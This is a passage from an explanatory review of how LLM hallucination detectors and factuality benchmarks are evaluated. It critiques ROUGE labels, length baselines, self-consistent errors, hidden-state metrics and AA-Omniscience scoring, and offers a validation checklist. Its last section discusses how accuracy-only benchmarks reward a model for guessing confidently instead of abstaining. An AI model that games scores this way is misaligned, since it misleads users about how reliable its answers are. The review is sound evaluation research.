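| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
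| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 | 0.511 | 0.515 |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

On Mistral, perplexity drops from one of the better detectors to barely better than guessing. Semantic entropy holds up best. With judge labels, its AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.85 on every combination of model, question set and prompt.

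Much of this is due to how ROUGE scores long answers. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813". The reference was "1813". Only one of the reply's 12 words matches, so its ROUGE-L score is 0.15 and it is labeled a hallucination. Any answer of six words or more scores below 0.3 against a one-word reference. Mistral's answers were often long despite the instruction to be brief, and on NQ-Open only 7.8% of them were correct according to ROUGE, compared with 39.0% according to the judge. A detector could therefore do well on the ROUGE labels just by separating short answers from long ones, and answer length beat all six detectors.

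Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing the content. With four repetitions, the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

The paper's abstract reports performance drops of "up to 45.9%". That figure is for perplexity, whose AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, and it is calculated by dividing the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the original score, as a reader would expect, gives a drop of 31%. The paper gives eRank's average fall on Llama as 20.2% in one table and 16.7% in another, mainly because the two tables divide by different figures. Neither way of calculating the drop is very informative, because an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Perplexity's lead over guessing shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three-quarters.

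The collapse also occurred mostly on Mistral. On Llama, perplexity's performance hardly changed, and that of length-normalised entropy improved. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, perplexity's average on Llama was practically the same with either set of labels, but its score for Mistral on NQ-Open still fell from 0.804 to 0.632. How much to discount the results of an older paper that used ROUGE labels therefore depends partly on how long the answers were.

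The paper's PR-AUC figures are hard to use. On TriviaQA, ROUGE marked 71% of Mistral's answers as hallucinations, so random guessing should give a PR-AUC of about 0.71. The paper reports a PR-AUC of 0.534 for eRank alongside an AUROC of 0.851. These can't both be right if hallucinations are the positive class, so the positive class probably changed somewhere in the calculation.

### Does length beat the detectors?

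Using a judge to label answers removes ROUGE's bias against long answers, but length was still a useful signal. Janiak and colleagues tested the length of the answer, the average length of the ten samples, and how much the samples varied in length as scores. The table shows average AUROCs over the three question sets, with judge labels and example answers in the prompt.

| Score | Llama | Mistral |
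|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Answer length | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length of samples | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Average length beat every detector on Mistral except semantic entropy, and variation in length slightly beat EigenScore on Llama. On average, semantic entropy stayed ahead of all three length heuristics, with or without example answers. The paper's claim that length heuristics can match or exceed semantic entropy holds only on some individual question sets.

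Much of EigenScore's performance may come from length, since its correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. Semantic entropy was less correlated with length, at 0.44 on Llama and 0.63 on Mistral.

Janiak and colleagues suggest that models elaborate to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that one early mistake leads to others. They also counted refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than a short answer such as "Paris". With example answers in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the NQ-Open questions and 924 of the SQuAD ones, which is more than a quarter of the answers labelled as hallucinations on those sets. Length may therefore be partly detecting abstention, which software can usually recognise without a hallucination detector.

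Santilli and colleagues also found that length did well with word-overlap labels, but in their tests it came last with judge labels. Since the papers used different models and prompts, the usefulness of length probably depends on how a particular model writes. Length is easy to compute, so any test of a detector should include it.

### The human check

The case against ROUGE depends on the judge being better, so Janiak and colleagues had three unpaid volunteers, recruited from friends and acquaintances, each label the same 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The volunteers agreed with one another with a kappa of 0.799. The judge's agreement with them was 0.723 and ROUGE's was 0.142. The paper doesn't define "agreement", but the published figures fit Cohen's kappa exactly if the volunteers marked 70 of the 200 answers as hallucinations. The counts below are reconstructed on that basis.

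| Grader | Hallucinations caught, of 70 | Sound answers wrongly flagged, of 130 | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 67 | 24 | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE | 67 | 100 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |

The text beside the original table describes ROUGE the opposite way, as having high precision but missing many hallucinations. The table is almost certainly right, because it matches the abstract and is consistent with ROUGE's tendency to reject long correct answers.

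The main text describes the sample as a random selection balanced to include cases where ROUGE and the judge conflict, while an appendix describes a set of deliberately chosen conflicts. Given the counts above, at most 130 of the 200 answers can be conflicts, so the appendix can't be describing the whole sample. Concentrating on conflicts is a good way to find out which grader to believe when they disagree, but it means that 0.723 and 0.142 don't estimate how well either grader agrees with people on ordinary answers. It also means the sample will contain too few of the mistakes that both graders make.

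The judge's errors matter because Janiak and colleagues scored the detectors against the judge's labels, not the volunteers'. The judge wrongly flagged 24 of 130 sound answers (18%). If those answers were longer than average, the results would still somewhat overstate how well length detects hallucinations. The check supports replacing ROUGE with a judge, but it doesn't show that the detectors' AUROCs are accurate to three decimal places.

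### What high confidence is worth

An AUROC averages over all pairs, so it doesn't show how often the highest-scoring answers are wrong. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) examined this directly by running six detectors on 600 answers from four open models, each with between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). Each model answered 50 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions, 50 from Natural Questions, which contains real search queries, and 50 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge.

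One detector, self-consistency, measures how much five sampled answers to the same question agree. Cherif sorted 600 answers by this confidence score and divided them into eight groups of 75. Hallucinations were less common in the most confident group than in the least confident, but they were still frequent. About 57% of all the answers were hallucinated. The rate was 73% in the least confident group, which had a mean confidence of 0.57, and 36%, or about 27 answers, in the most confident group, which had a mean of 0.93.

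The 36% figure won't necessarily hold for other models. It comes from only 75 answers, which gives a 95% interval of about 26% to 47%, and the question sets differed greatly in difficulty. The models hallucinated on 93% of the TruthfulQA questions, 74% of the Natural Questions and 2.5% of the ARC questions. A detector that ignored the answer and checked only whether the question came from ARC would have an AUROC of about 0.87 on the pooled data, while the best real detector, in which the model rates its own answer, reached 0.688. Pooled results like these can reward a score for recognising easy questions, so each set needs its own figure. Self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.68 on TruthfulQA, 0.64 on Natural Questions and 0.93 on ARC, but the ARC figure is based on only five hallucinated answers.

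HalluScan also contains real examples of detectors that did better on ranking than on calibration, or the reverse. Self-consistency had the second-best AUROC, 0.638, but a poor ECE of 0.372. Semantic entropy had the best ECE, 0.083, but an AUROC of only 0.527, so someone who chose a detector for its calibration alone would have picked one that could hardly tell true answers from false.

Even the 0.527 overstates performance, because Cherif reversed the scores of semantic entropy and two other detectors before reporting results. These detectors had tended to rate correct answers as more suspicious than hallucinated ones. Cherif attributes this, for semantic entropy, to small models often repeating the same popular misconception when they are wrong and phrasing correct answers in more varied ways. That is plausible, but someone using a detector on unlabelled answers would not know to reverse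 its scores.

Cherif also proposes HalluScore (unrelated to the Arabic dataset of that name), which combines factual errors, coherence and fabrication into one number for each answer. Its correlation with an automatic measure of quality was 0.10 on the held-out answers. Cherif reports this as statistically significant, but with about 180 answers a correlation that small could easily arise by chance.

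### Tests that give away the answer

Some datasets accidentally make detection easy. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, examined six commonly used datasets and found that four put the reference answer in the prompt. Their crude text-similarity score, computed without access to any model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, one of the four, and between 0.69 and 0.89 on the other three. A detector that uses hidden states could score just as well on these datasets by picking up the same differences in wording.

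In the remaining two datasets, models had written the answers freely. The text score was no better than guessing there, and most detectors did little better. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 methods on Llama-3.3-70B and three of them on 11 other open models. On HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, two classifiers trained on labelled hidden states reached about 0.91, while the methods that use no labels stayed near chance. However, an automatic judge produced HaluBench's labels, so the classifiers may partly have learned to predict the judge.

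On RAGTruth, where experts labelled answers based on supplied documents, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. This is discouraging but not conclusive, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing, which leaves about 100 RAGTruth answers. In a test that small, a detector with no skill would usually score between 0.38 and 0.62, so the test could miss a weak but real signal.

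*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) also tested detectors on answers based on documents. It found that the detectors had plenty of room for improvement and that a basic judge model was competitive with the specialised methods.

### Evidence from frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from small or medium-sized open models, partly because many detectors need access that commercial providers don't give. Janiak and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Cherif used models with at most 3 billion, and *PARALLAX* used models with 3.8 to 72 billion.

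Goh and Mueller used five recent commercial models to test CONSTRUCT, their own company's method. The test is useful evidence that trust scores can find errors in the output of strong models, but the models were copying facts out of documents. It doesn't show whether semantic entropy or perplexity would catch a false claim that one of these models made from memory.

Goh and Mueller also found major errors in the reference outputs of every public dataset they studied for this task, so they corrected some and wrote others themselves. Reference errors make up a larger share of the apparent errors when the model is strong. If a model is wrong 3% of the time and the reference is wrong another 3% of the time, about half of the apparent errors come from the dataset.

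Testing a strong model also takes more questions. If a model gets 95% of its answers right, 200 answers contain only about ten false ones, and an AUROC computed from so few could easily be off by 0.1 in either direction. Researchers can collect more false answers by choosing harder questions, but then they are testing the score on questions that users may rarely ask.

### A checklist for validating a score

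1. Test the model that people will use, on answers it wrote itself to the kind of question they will ask. The prompt must not contain the reference answer.
2. Write down the labelling rule, and label abstentions separately. Report the results with and without them.
3. If a grader assigns the labels, have people check a random sample, not just the cases where two graders disagree. Compare the grader's mistakes on short and long answers.
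4. Don't use the same model as both grader and detector, because its mistakes may appear in both the labels and the scores.
5. Fix the direction of the score, the temperature, the layer and any weights before looking at the test labels.
6. State how many true and false answers the test contains. Calculate a 95% interval for AUROC by redrawing the answers at random, with replacement, about 1,000 times. Don't rely on the interval if there are only a handful of false answers.
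7. Give AUROC for each question set as well as for the pooled answers. With PR-AUC, state which class is the one to be found and how common it is.
8. If users will see the score as a probability, report the share of true answers in each bin, with the number of answers, as well as the ECE. Look hardest at the top bin, because those are the answers people will trust.
9. Compare the score with answer length, with a text-only baseline and with a plain judge model. A complicated method that can't clearly beat these isn't worth running.
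10. Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including any training. The AUROC should fall to about 0.5, and if it doesn't, something is leaking.
11. Test the score on a dataset that played no part in building it. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that all the detectors they analysed performed close to random on unfamiliar data.

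## False answers that score well

Some false answers score as well as true ones because the model gives them just as consistently. Suppose someone asks a model which human-made structure is visible to the naked eye from the Moon, and it answers "the Great Wall of China" in all ten samples. This is a common misconception, as the wall isn't visible from there. But the ten answers have the same meaning, so their semantic entropy is 0. The entropy is also 0 if the model answers "Paris" ten times when asked for the capital of France, so no threshold can separate the false answer from the true one.

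Other scores based on disagreement have the same problem. The self-consistency score that Cherif tested compares the claims in each pair of samples. It divides the number of claims the two samples share by the number that appear in either, averages over the pairs, and subtracts the result from 1. Identical answers always score 0, meaning no sign of hallucination. Drawing more samples only gives a more precise estimate of how often the model answers "the Great Wall". Token probabilities are unlikely to help either, because a model that has learned the misconception well will give those words high probabilities.

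Farquhar and colleagues claim only that semantic entropy detects confabulations, not mistakes that a model makes every time. Using it as a general hallucination score therefore goes beyond what they claim.

Semantic entropy can be worse than guessing on steady errors. An error with an entropy of 0 can tie with a true answer, which counts as half in the AUROC, but it can never have a higher entropy than a true answer. If 80% of the true answers also have an entropy of 0, the AUROC is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

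### How common steady errors are

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these mistakes self-consistent errors. They took each model's answer at temperature 0 and, when it was wrong, sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent only if an entailment classifier judged all 16 answers equivalent.

Tan and colleagues counted errors on trivia and science questions for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. If a small model makes 300 inconsistent errors and 100 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 100 of each, the self-consistent share rises from 25% to 50%. A score based on disagreement would then miss a larger share of the larger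 model's errors. They didn't test commercial models, so the trend may not continue for frontier models.

They then tested detectors on each kind of error separately, using equal numbers of errors and leaving out refusals. The table gives the range of AUROCs across two question sets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
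| Average token log-probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Hidden-state classifier, trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Hidden-state classifier, trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

The result for semantic entropy is nearly true by definition, because Tan and colleagues sorted the errors by agreement and then tested a score that measures agreement. The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't compare samples. They also did worse on self-consistent errors, which suggests that even the hidden states carry less evidence of these mistakes.

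Darshan and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this circularity in *The Detectability Gap*. They drew three answers per question from each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and looked at the questions on which all three were wrong. They call an error a "Ghost" if at least two of the three answers match. For example, when asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, one model said baseball three times, but he plays football. Ghosts made up 16% to 77% of hallucinations, depending on the model and question set. When Darshan and colleagues required matching answers to entail each other, the range fell to 7% to 56%. At least one Ghost was a refusal, in which a model replied three times that it could not determine the religion of St George's Cathedral because several cathedrals have that name.

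A score based on disagreement had an AUROC between 0.34 and 0.55 on Ghosts and between 0.80 and 0.96 on other errors. Darshan and colleagues then kept the same groups but measured how much the full responses varied in wording or meaning. Ghosts were still harder to detect for every model and question set, with an AUROC 0.08 to 0.29 lower. Because these measures used the same three responses that had defined the groups, the researchers also tested one model by sorting its errors into groups with nine samples and scoring them with nine others. The gap remained clear on two question sets but was small on the third.

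Two of the models were diffusion models, which write by filling in masked text over many steps. A classifier that used only the steps of each response, without comparing responses, scored between 0.60 and 0.79 on Ghosts. These errors are therefore harder to detect than others, but not impossible.

### Confident mistakes about things the model knows

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for answers that met three conditions:

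1. The model knows the answer, meaning that it gave the right one in six out of six attempts.
2. It gives a wrong answer when the same question follows a different introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project.
3. Its certainty in the wrong answer is above a threshold. They measured certainty by the probability of the first token, by that token's lead over the next most likely one, or by semantic entropy.

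The threshold was the one that best separated right from wrong answers when there were equal numbers of each. A threshold chosen using their natural proportions would have been less strict, so more wrong answers would have scored above it.

Of the wrong answers that met the first two conditions, 10% to 40% also met the third, so the share of all answers is smaller. A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), gives figures for more ordinary prompts. Three models without instruction tuning (training to follow requests) gave wrong answers to 4% to 11% of the questions they knew the answer to. Across all the models, 9% to 43% of such mistakes were made with high certainty. Multiplying the two upper figures suggests that those three models made confident mistakes on at most about 5% of the questions they knew.

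Gemma-2-27B made its mistakes with about the same certainty as Gemma-2-9B, or slightly more, but one pair of models is thin evidence about the effect of size. Instruction tuning seemed to matter more. About 20% of the original Mistral model's mistakes had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. After instruction tuning, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues found that withholding uncertain answers left many mistakes in place, whichever certainty measure they used. The worst measure counted the different answers the model gave over repeated samples. In *HACK*, prompts that ask the model to reflect did worst on high-certainty mistakes, certainty scores did next worst, and classifiers trained on hidden states did best. Including more high-certainty mistakes in the training data improved on existing methods by 1% to 5%.

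Some of these confident mistakes are probably correct answers that were marked wrong. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* prints six examples, and at least two of the "wrong" answers look right. Asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, a model answered Molly Parker, who played her in the remake, but the reference answer is June Lockhart, from the original series. Another model gave "species richness", the standard term for the number of different species in an area, but the reference answer is "biodiversity". Models tend to be confident when they are right, so mislabeled correct answers are probably more common in the high-certainty group. The researchers removed many doubtful cases with automatic rules, and in *HACK* they found only one essentially correct answer among 40 supposed hallucinations. But they drew those 40 from hallucinations in general, so the proportion may be higher among the confident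 ones.

These mistakes also differ from the Great Wall example because a different prompt can produce the right answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues compared the high-certainty mistakes that a model made after each of two different introductions. Of the mistakes made after at least one introduction, between 7% and 36% were made after both. This is more than expected by chance, but most of the mistakes didn't recur. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) similarly separates errors that depend on the prompt from persistent errors that don't, and argues that measuring uncertainty cannot address the persistent ones.

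### What hidden-state scores respond to

A score that detects one kind of bad answer can miss another. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested three hidden-state statistics on answers with known flaws. A high value of the first or third statistic is supposed to indicate a hallucination, and they treated high values of the second the same way in their tests.

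- The hidden score is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues calculated from the hidden states of a text's tokens, as in LLM-Check. It measures how spread out the hidden states are.
- Matrix entropy uses the same eigenvalues but measures how evenly the variation is divided among directions. If q is an eigenvalue's share of the total, matrix entropy is −(sum of q × log q).
- The attention score measures how much weight the model gives each token when processing that same token, compared with the tokens before it.

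The researchers wrote the answers from a template, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", and had Llama-3.1-8B read them. The questions covered multiplication, the years of historical events, and how often a word appears in a list. To create flaws, they changed the number, cut the answer short, answered a different question, or repeated the answer with conflicting numbers. These are the AUROCs for the most severe version of each flaw:

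| Flaw | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number, mathematics | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Wrong number, history | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Wrong number, counting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Wrong number, all subjects together | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Irrelevant answer, all subjects | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Incomplete answer, all subjects | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| Incoherent answer, all subjects | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

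On the pooled questions, all three statistics were much better at detecting irrelevant answers than factual errors. Pooling subjects makes detection worse because the typical value of each statistic varies more between subjects than between right and wrong answers.

The hidden score and the attention score were far below chance on incoherent answers, nearly always giving self-contradictory answers safer scores than correct ones. Matrix entropy separated incoherent answers from correct ones perfectly but was below chance on incomplete answers. Length may explain much of this pattern. The incoherent answers were long because they repeated themselves, and the incomplete ones were short. Matrix entropy can rise with the number of tokens, while the other two scores are per-token averages and may fall when a text repeats itself.

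These figures are probably optimistic because Yeats and colleagues report the best layer separately for each cell of the table. The model was also reading answers it hadn't written. A wrong product that it would never have given may leave a trace in its hidden states that its own consistent errors don't.

Yeats and colleagues reduced the differences between subjects by comparing each answer with copies in which they had raised or lowered the number by 1, 2 or 5. With all subjects pooled, the AUROC for small numerical errors rose from about 0.55 to 0.96 for the hidden score and matrix entropy, and to 0.89 for the attention score. This works for numbers, which have obvious neighbours, but it is harder to choose neighbours for an answer like "Great Wall of China". It may also fail if the model has learned a wrong date, because that date could stand out from its neighbours just as the right one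 would.

### True answers that score badly

The opposite error is to give a true answer a low trust score. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues found many correct answers with low certainty, even though the models had answered the same questions correctly six times out of six. Darshan and colleagues collected answers from one model, Dream, for which the disagreement score had an AUROC of 0.34 on Ghosts in one question set, meaning it rated these repeated mistakes as safer than correct answers about two-thirds of the time. But they counted a question as correct if any of the three samples contained the right answer, so wrong samples caused some of the disagreement on those questions.

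A true answer may score badly because the fact is rare. For example, Darshan and colleagues ask who composed "The Dam Busters March" (Eric Coates). A model that had seen this only a few times in training might say Coates in four samples out of ten and name more famous composers in the other six, so the correct answer would have low agreement.

A true answer may also vary in wording or detail from sample to sample. If five samples all say that Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, but each adds a different true fact, any two samples make three distinct claims between them and share only one. The self-consistency measure that Cherif tested gives these samples a hallucination score of 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, while the Great Wall answer scores 0. Semantic entropy handles rewording better, but it can still treat answers that differ only in precision as having different meanings.

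Some questions have several right answers. Darshan and colleagues used the question "Who composed 'Hello'?", with Masaharu Fukuyama as the reference answer. A model that alternated between Lionel Richie and Adele would be naming writers of two well-known songs with that title, but it would score poorly for consistency and be labeled "wrong". The disagreement between its answers would be a reason to ask which song the user means, and wouldn't show that the model made anything up.

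Hidden-state scores can penalise honest hedging. Yeats and colleagues inserted words such as "probably" or "maybe" into correct answers and treated the results as a type of hallucination. In mathematics, all three statistics separated the hedged answers from the plain ones with an AUROC of 0.99. A detector built on these statistics might therefore flag a correct answer because it was hedged.

Moving the threshold can't fix both kinds of error, because a stricter threshold withholds more true answers but still lets through a misconception with a perfect score.

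### What a second model can catch

If one model repeats a mistake, another may not make it. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They therefore ran each answer through a second model, trained a classifier on that model's hidden states, and combined its score with that of the original model's classifier. On self-consistent errors, this raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they came from different sets.

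The choice of second model made a difference. For science answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the original classifier had an AUROC of 0.825, and adding a second model changed it as follows:

| Second model | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.879 |

Llama-3.1-70B reached 0.874 on its own, so the original model's hidden states added almost nothing. This could be useful for commercial models, because an open model could process their answers without access to their internals. Tan and colleagues didn't test this use, and the method still needs labelled answers for training.

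The second model can also answer the question itself. SAC3, described in Alansari and Luqman's survey, rephrases the question and compares answers from different models. The rephrasing may catch mistakes that depend on the prompt's wording, and the second model may catch some that don't. According to Tan and colleagues, methods that sample from two models need 10 to 20 extra answers per question, whereas their classifier needs the second model to read the text only once.

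Disagreement between two models doesn't show which one is wrong. Suppose a model gives 900 true answers and 100 false ones that it repeats consistently, and a second model disputes 90 of the false answers and 90 of the true ones. The second model catches 90% of the errors, but half of the 180 answers it flags are true.

The 9.6% overlap may also understate how often models share common misconceptions. Different developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a false belief that appears on thousands of web pages is likely to reach both models. *HACK* reports similarly low overlaps between models, from 0.09 to 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical sets of mistakes. But it measured this on questions that both models could answer correctly, which excludes misconceptions that both had learned. Two models can therefore have a low average overlap on trivia and still share misconceptions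 like the one about the Great Wall. A second model from a different developer is still a sensible choice, but its agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from an independent source.

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, propose a test that needs only the original model. They add a little random noise to the numerical form of the question and examine the gradient, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make its answer more likely. Their score is:

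size of the original gradient × (1 − similarity in direction between the original and noisy gradients)

They expect a high score for a mistake the model has memorised from a few examples, because such a memory should be easily disturbed, and a low score for a fact it has learned from many different contexts. They report that the method clearly outperforms scores based on entropy or on static hidden states. But their reasoning suggests that popular misconceptions would also get low scores, because those also appear in many different contexts.

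Retrieval offers evidence from outside the models. *Rethinking Hallucinations* suggests checking persistent errors against external knowledge. A reliable article about the Great Wall would contradict the misconception however confident the model was. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues tested how many of these errors retrieval would catch. It would catch an error only if the search found a relevant, accurate document and the grader detected the contradiction. If the search returns a page that repeats the misconception, the false answer will match it and pass.

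## Combining many answers into one number for a model

A model score reduces thousands of labels to one number. Whoever designs the score has to choose what to count, what to divide it by, and how many points to give an abstention. These choices can change which of two models ranks higher, even when every label is correct.

AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall from Jackson and colleagues, shows the effect clearly because its three scores are computed from the same answers. At its launch in November 2025, it had 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics. GPT-5 wrote the questions from published sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. The models answered from memory, without web search, and were told in the prompt that saying they didn't know was better than giving a wrong answer. Another model graded the replies.

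If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unanswered questions, the three scores are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Jackson and colleagues leave correct answers out of the hallucination rate because they want it to measure how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't know the answer.

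Any two of these scores determine the third. Multiplying the hallucination rate by the share of questions that the model didn't get right gives the share of all questions that it answered wrong. The index is the accuracy minus that share, times 100.

### The launch results

The table shows four models from the launch. The last three columns follow from the first two, apart from small rounding errors. "Definite answers" are answers the grader labelled correct or incorrect.

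| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of definite answers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% | −10 |

Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four, and Jackson and colleagues ranked it first on that measure in their launch announcement. Someone who chose Haiku over Grok 4 for its low rate would have received fewer wrong answers in total, but a larger share of its definite answers would have been wrong (58%, compared with 50% for Grok 4).

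Partly correct replies don't change this much. One model attempted only 42% of the questions, and every other model attempted at least 65%, so the 42% is almost certainly Haiku's. That leaves about 4% of the questions for its partly correct replies. Even if they all count as good answers, about 52% of Haiku's attempts were wrong, which is still slightly worse than Grok 4.

The hallucination rate is useful for systems that can send declined questions to a search engine. Haiku declined most of the questions it couldn't answer, and Jackson and colleagues suggest using models like Haiku in such systems. For a product that shows the model's answers directly to users, the share of definite answers that are wrong is more informative, but it isn't one of the three published scores.

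The index separates Grok 4 from GPT-5 (high), though both got 39% of the questions right. GPT-5 guessed more often on the rest and scored about ten points lower. Claude 4.1 Opus got fewer right than either but had the highest index of all 36 models, at 4.8.

Adding up all the questions also determines how much each subject counts toward the overall score. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, while GPT-5.1 led in business and Grok 4 led in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. An engineer choosing a model should therefore find the score for their field more useful than the overall score.

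### When learning more raises the hallucination rate

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers from its denominator, so it can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its rate is 20/40, or 50%. After more training, it correctly answers 10 of the questions it used to decline, and nothing else changes. Its rate rises to 20/30, or 67%.

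Reports about the benchmark often leave out the denominator of the hallucination rate. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* announced "a new record for not hallucinating", based on a "non-hallucination rate" of 78%, which is 100% minus Grok 4.20's hallucination rate of 22%. The article correctly explains that the figure covers cases where the model didn't have the answer. But the figure doesn't support the claim that Grok 4.20 "hallucinates less than any other model tested" if readers take that to mean it gives fewer false answers. A model with a 22% rate that gets 25% of the questions right gives wrong answers to 16.5% of them, while a model with a 40% rate that gets 60% right gives wrong answers to 16%.

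A blog post by arrowtsx (2026), *Bigger models are not the way*, takes hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5 and 28% for GLM-5.2 and concludes that GPT-5.5 "hallucinates 3x more". The two rates alone aren't enough to compare how many false answers the models gave, because that also depends on how many questions each answered correctly. If GPT-5.5 had answered 55% of the questions correctly and GLM-5.2 only 25%, their wrong answers would make up 39% and 21% of all the questions, so GPT-5.5 would have given fewer than twice as many false answers as GLM-5.2.

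### A model that never answers

A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero and an accuracy of zero. Its index is also zero, because it neither gains nor loses points. Jackson and colleagues note that this index would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models at launch, since only three scored above zero. They list this as a limitation, but add that no real model came close to declining everything.

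As of September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, at 1%, probably because it seldom answers. It has only about a billion parameters, so it is unlikely to know many facts that only experts would be expected to know, and it must have declined or only partly answered nearly all the questions it didn't get right. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, and GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the index, at 44. A buyer who looked only at the hallucination rate would have chosen MiniCPM5-1B over both.

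Fourth place on the index for a model that never answers is easier to defend. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, most of the models at launch did at least as much harm as good on these questions, so a user would have lost nothing by getting no answers from them. The result looks absurd only if a right answer does more good than a wrong one does harm. That may well be true, for instance when users can check answers easily, but then the index needs a smaller penalty for wrong answers.

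In IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, Kate Soule, who manages technical products for IBM's Granite models, criticizes the field for currently putting accuracy above all else. She adds that a model that answers every question with "I don't know" isn't very useful either.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such a rule, because an abstention always earns zero, while a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average.

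A model can raise its accuracy score by guessing, even when it knows nothing about the questions. If it guessed the birthdays of 3,650 strangers at random, it would get about ten right and 3,640 wrong on average. Its accuracy would then be higher than that of a model that said it didn't know every time.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate each response from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an abstention may score lower than a passable response containing hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't be enough, because developers will keep tuning their models for the established benchmarks, nearly all of which reward guessing.

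Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a model has a probability q of being right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k points, the average score from answering is:

q − (1 − q) × k

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, when q / (1 − q) is greater than k. To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, the test should therefore use:

k = t / (1 − t)

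A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3, and 90% gives 9. (The paper mistakenly prints 2 as the penalty for 75%. By its own formula, a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the score is ordinary accuracy.

Consider a model that judges its own chances correctly. In a test of 100 questions, it has a 95% chance of being right on 40, a 60% chance on 30 and a 20% chance on the other 30. It could follow any of four policies, with these results on average:

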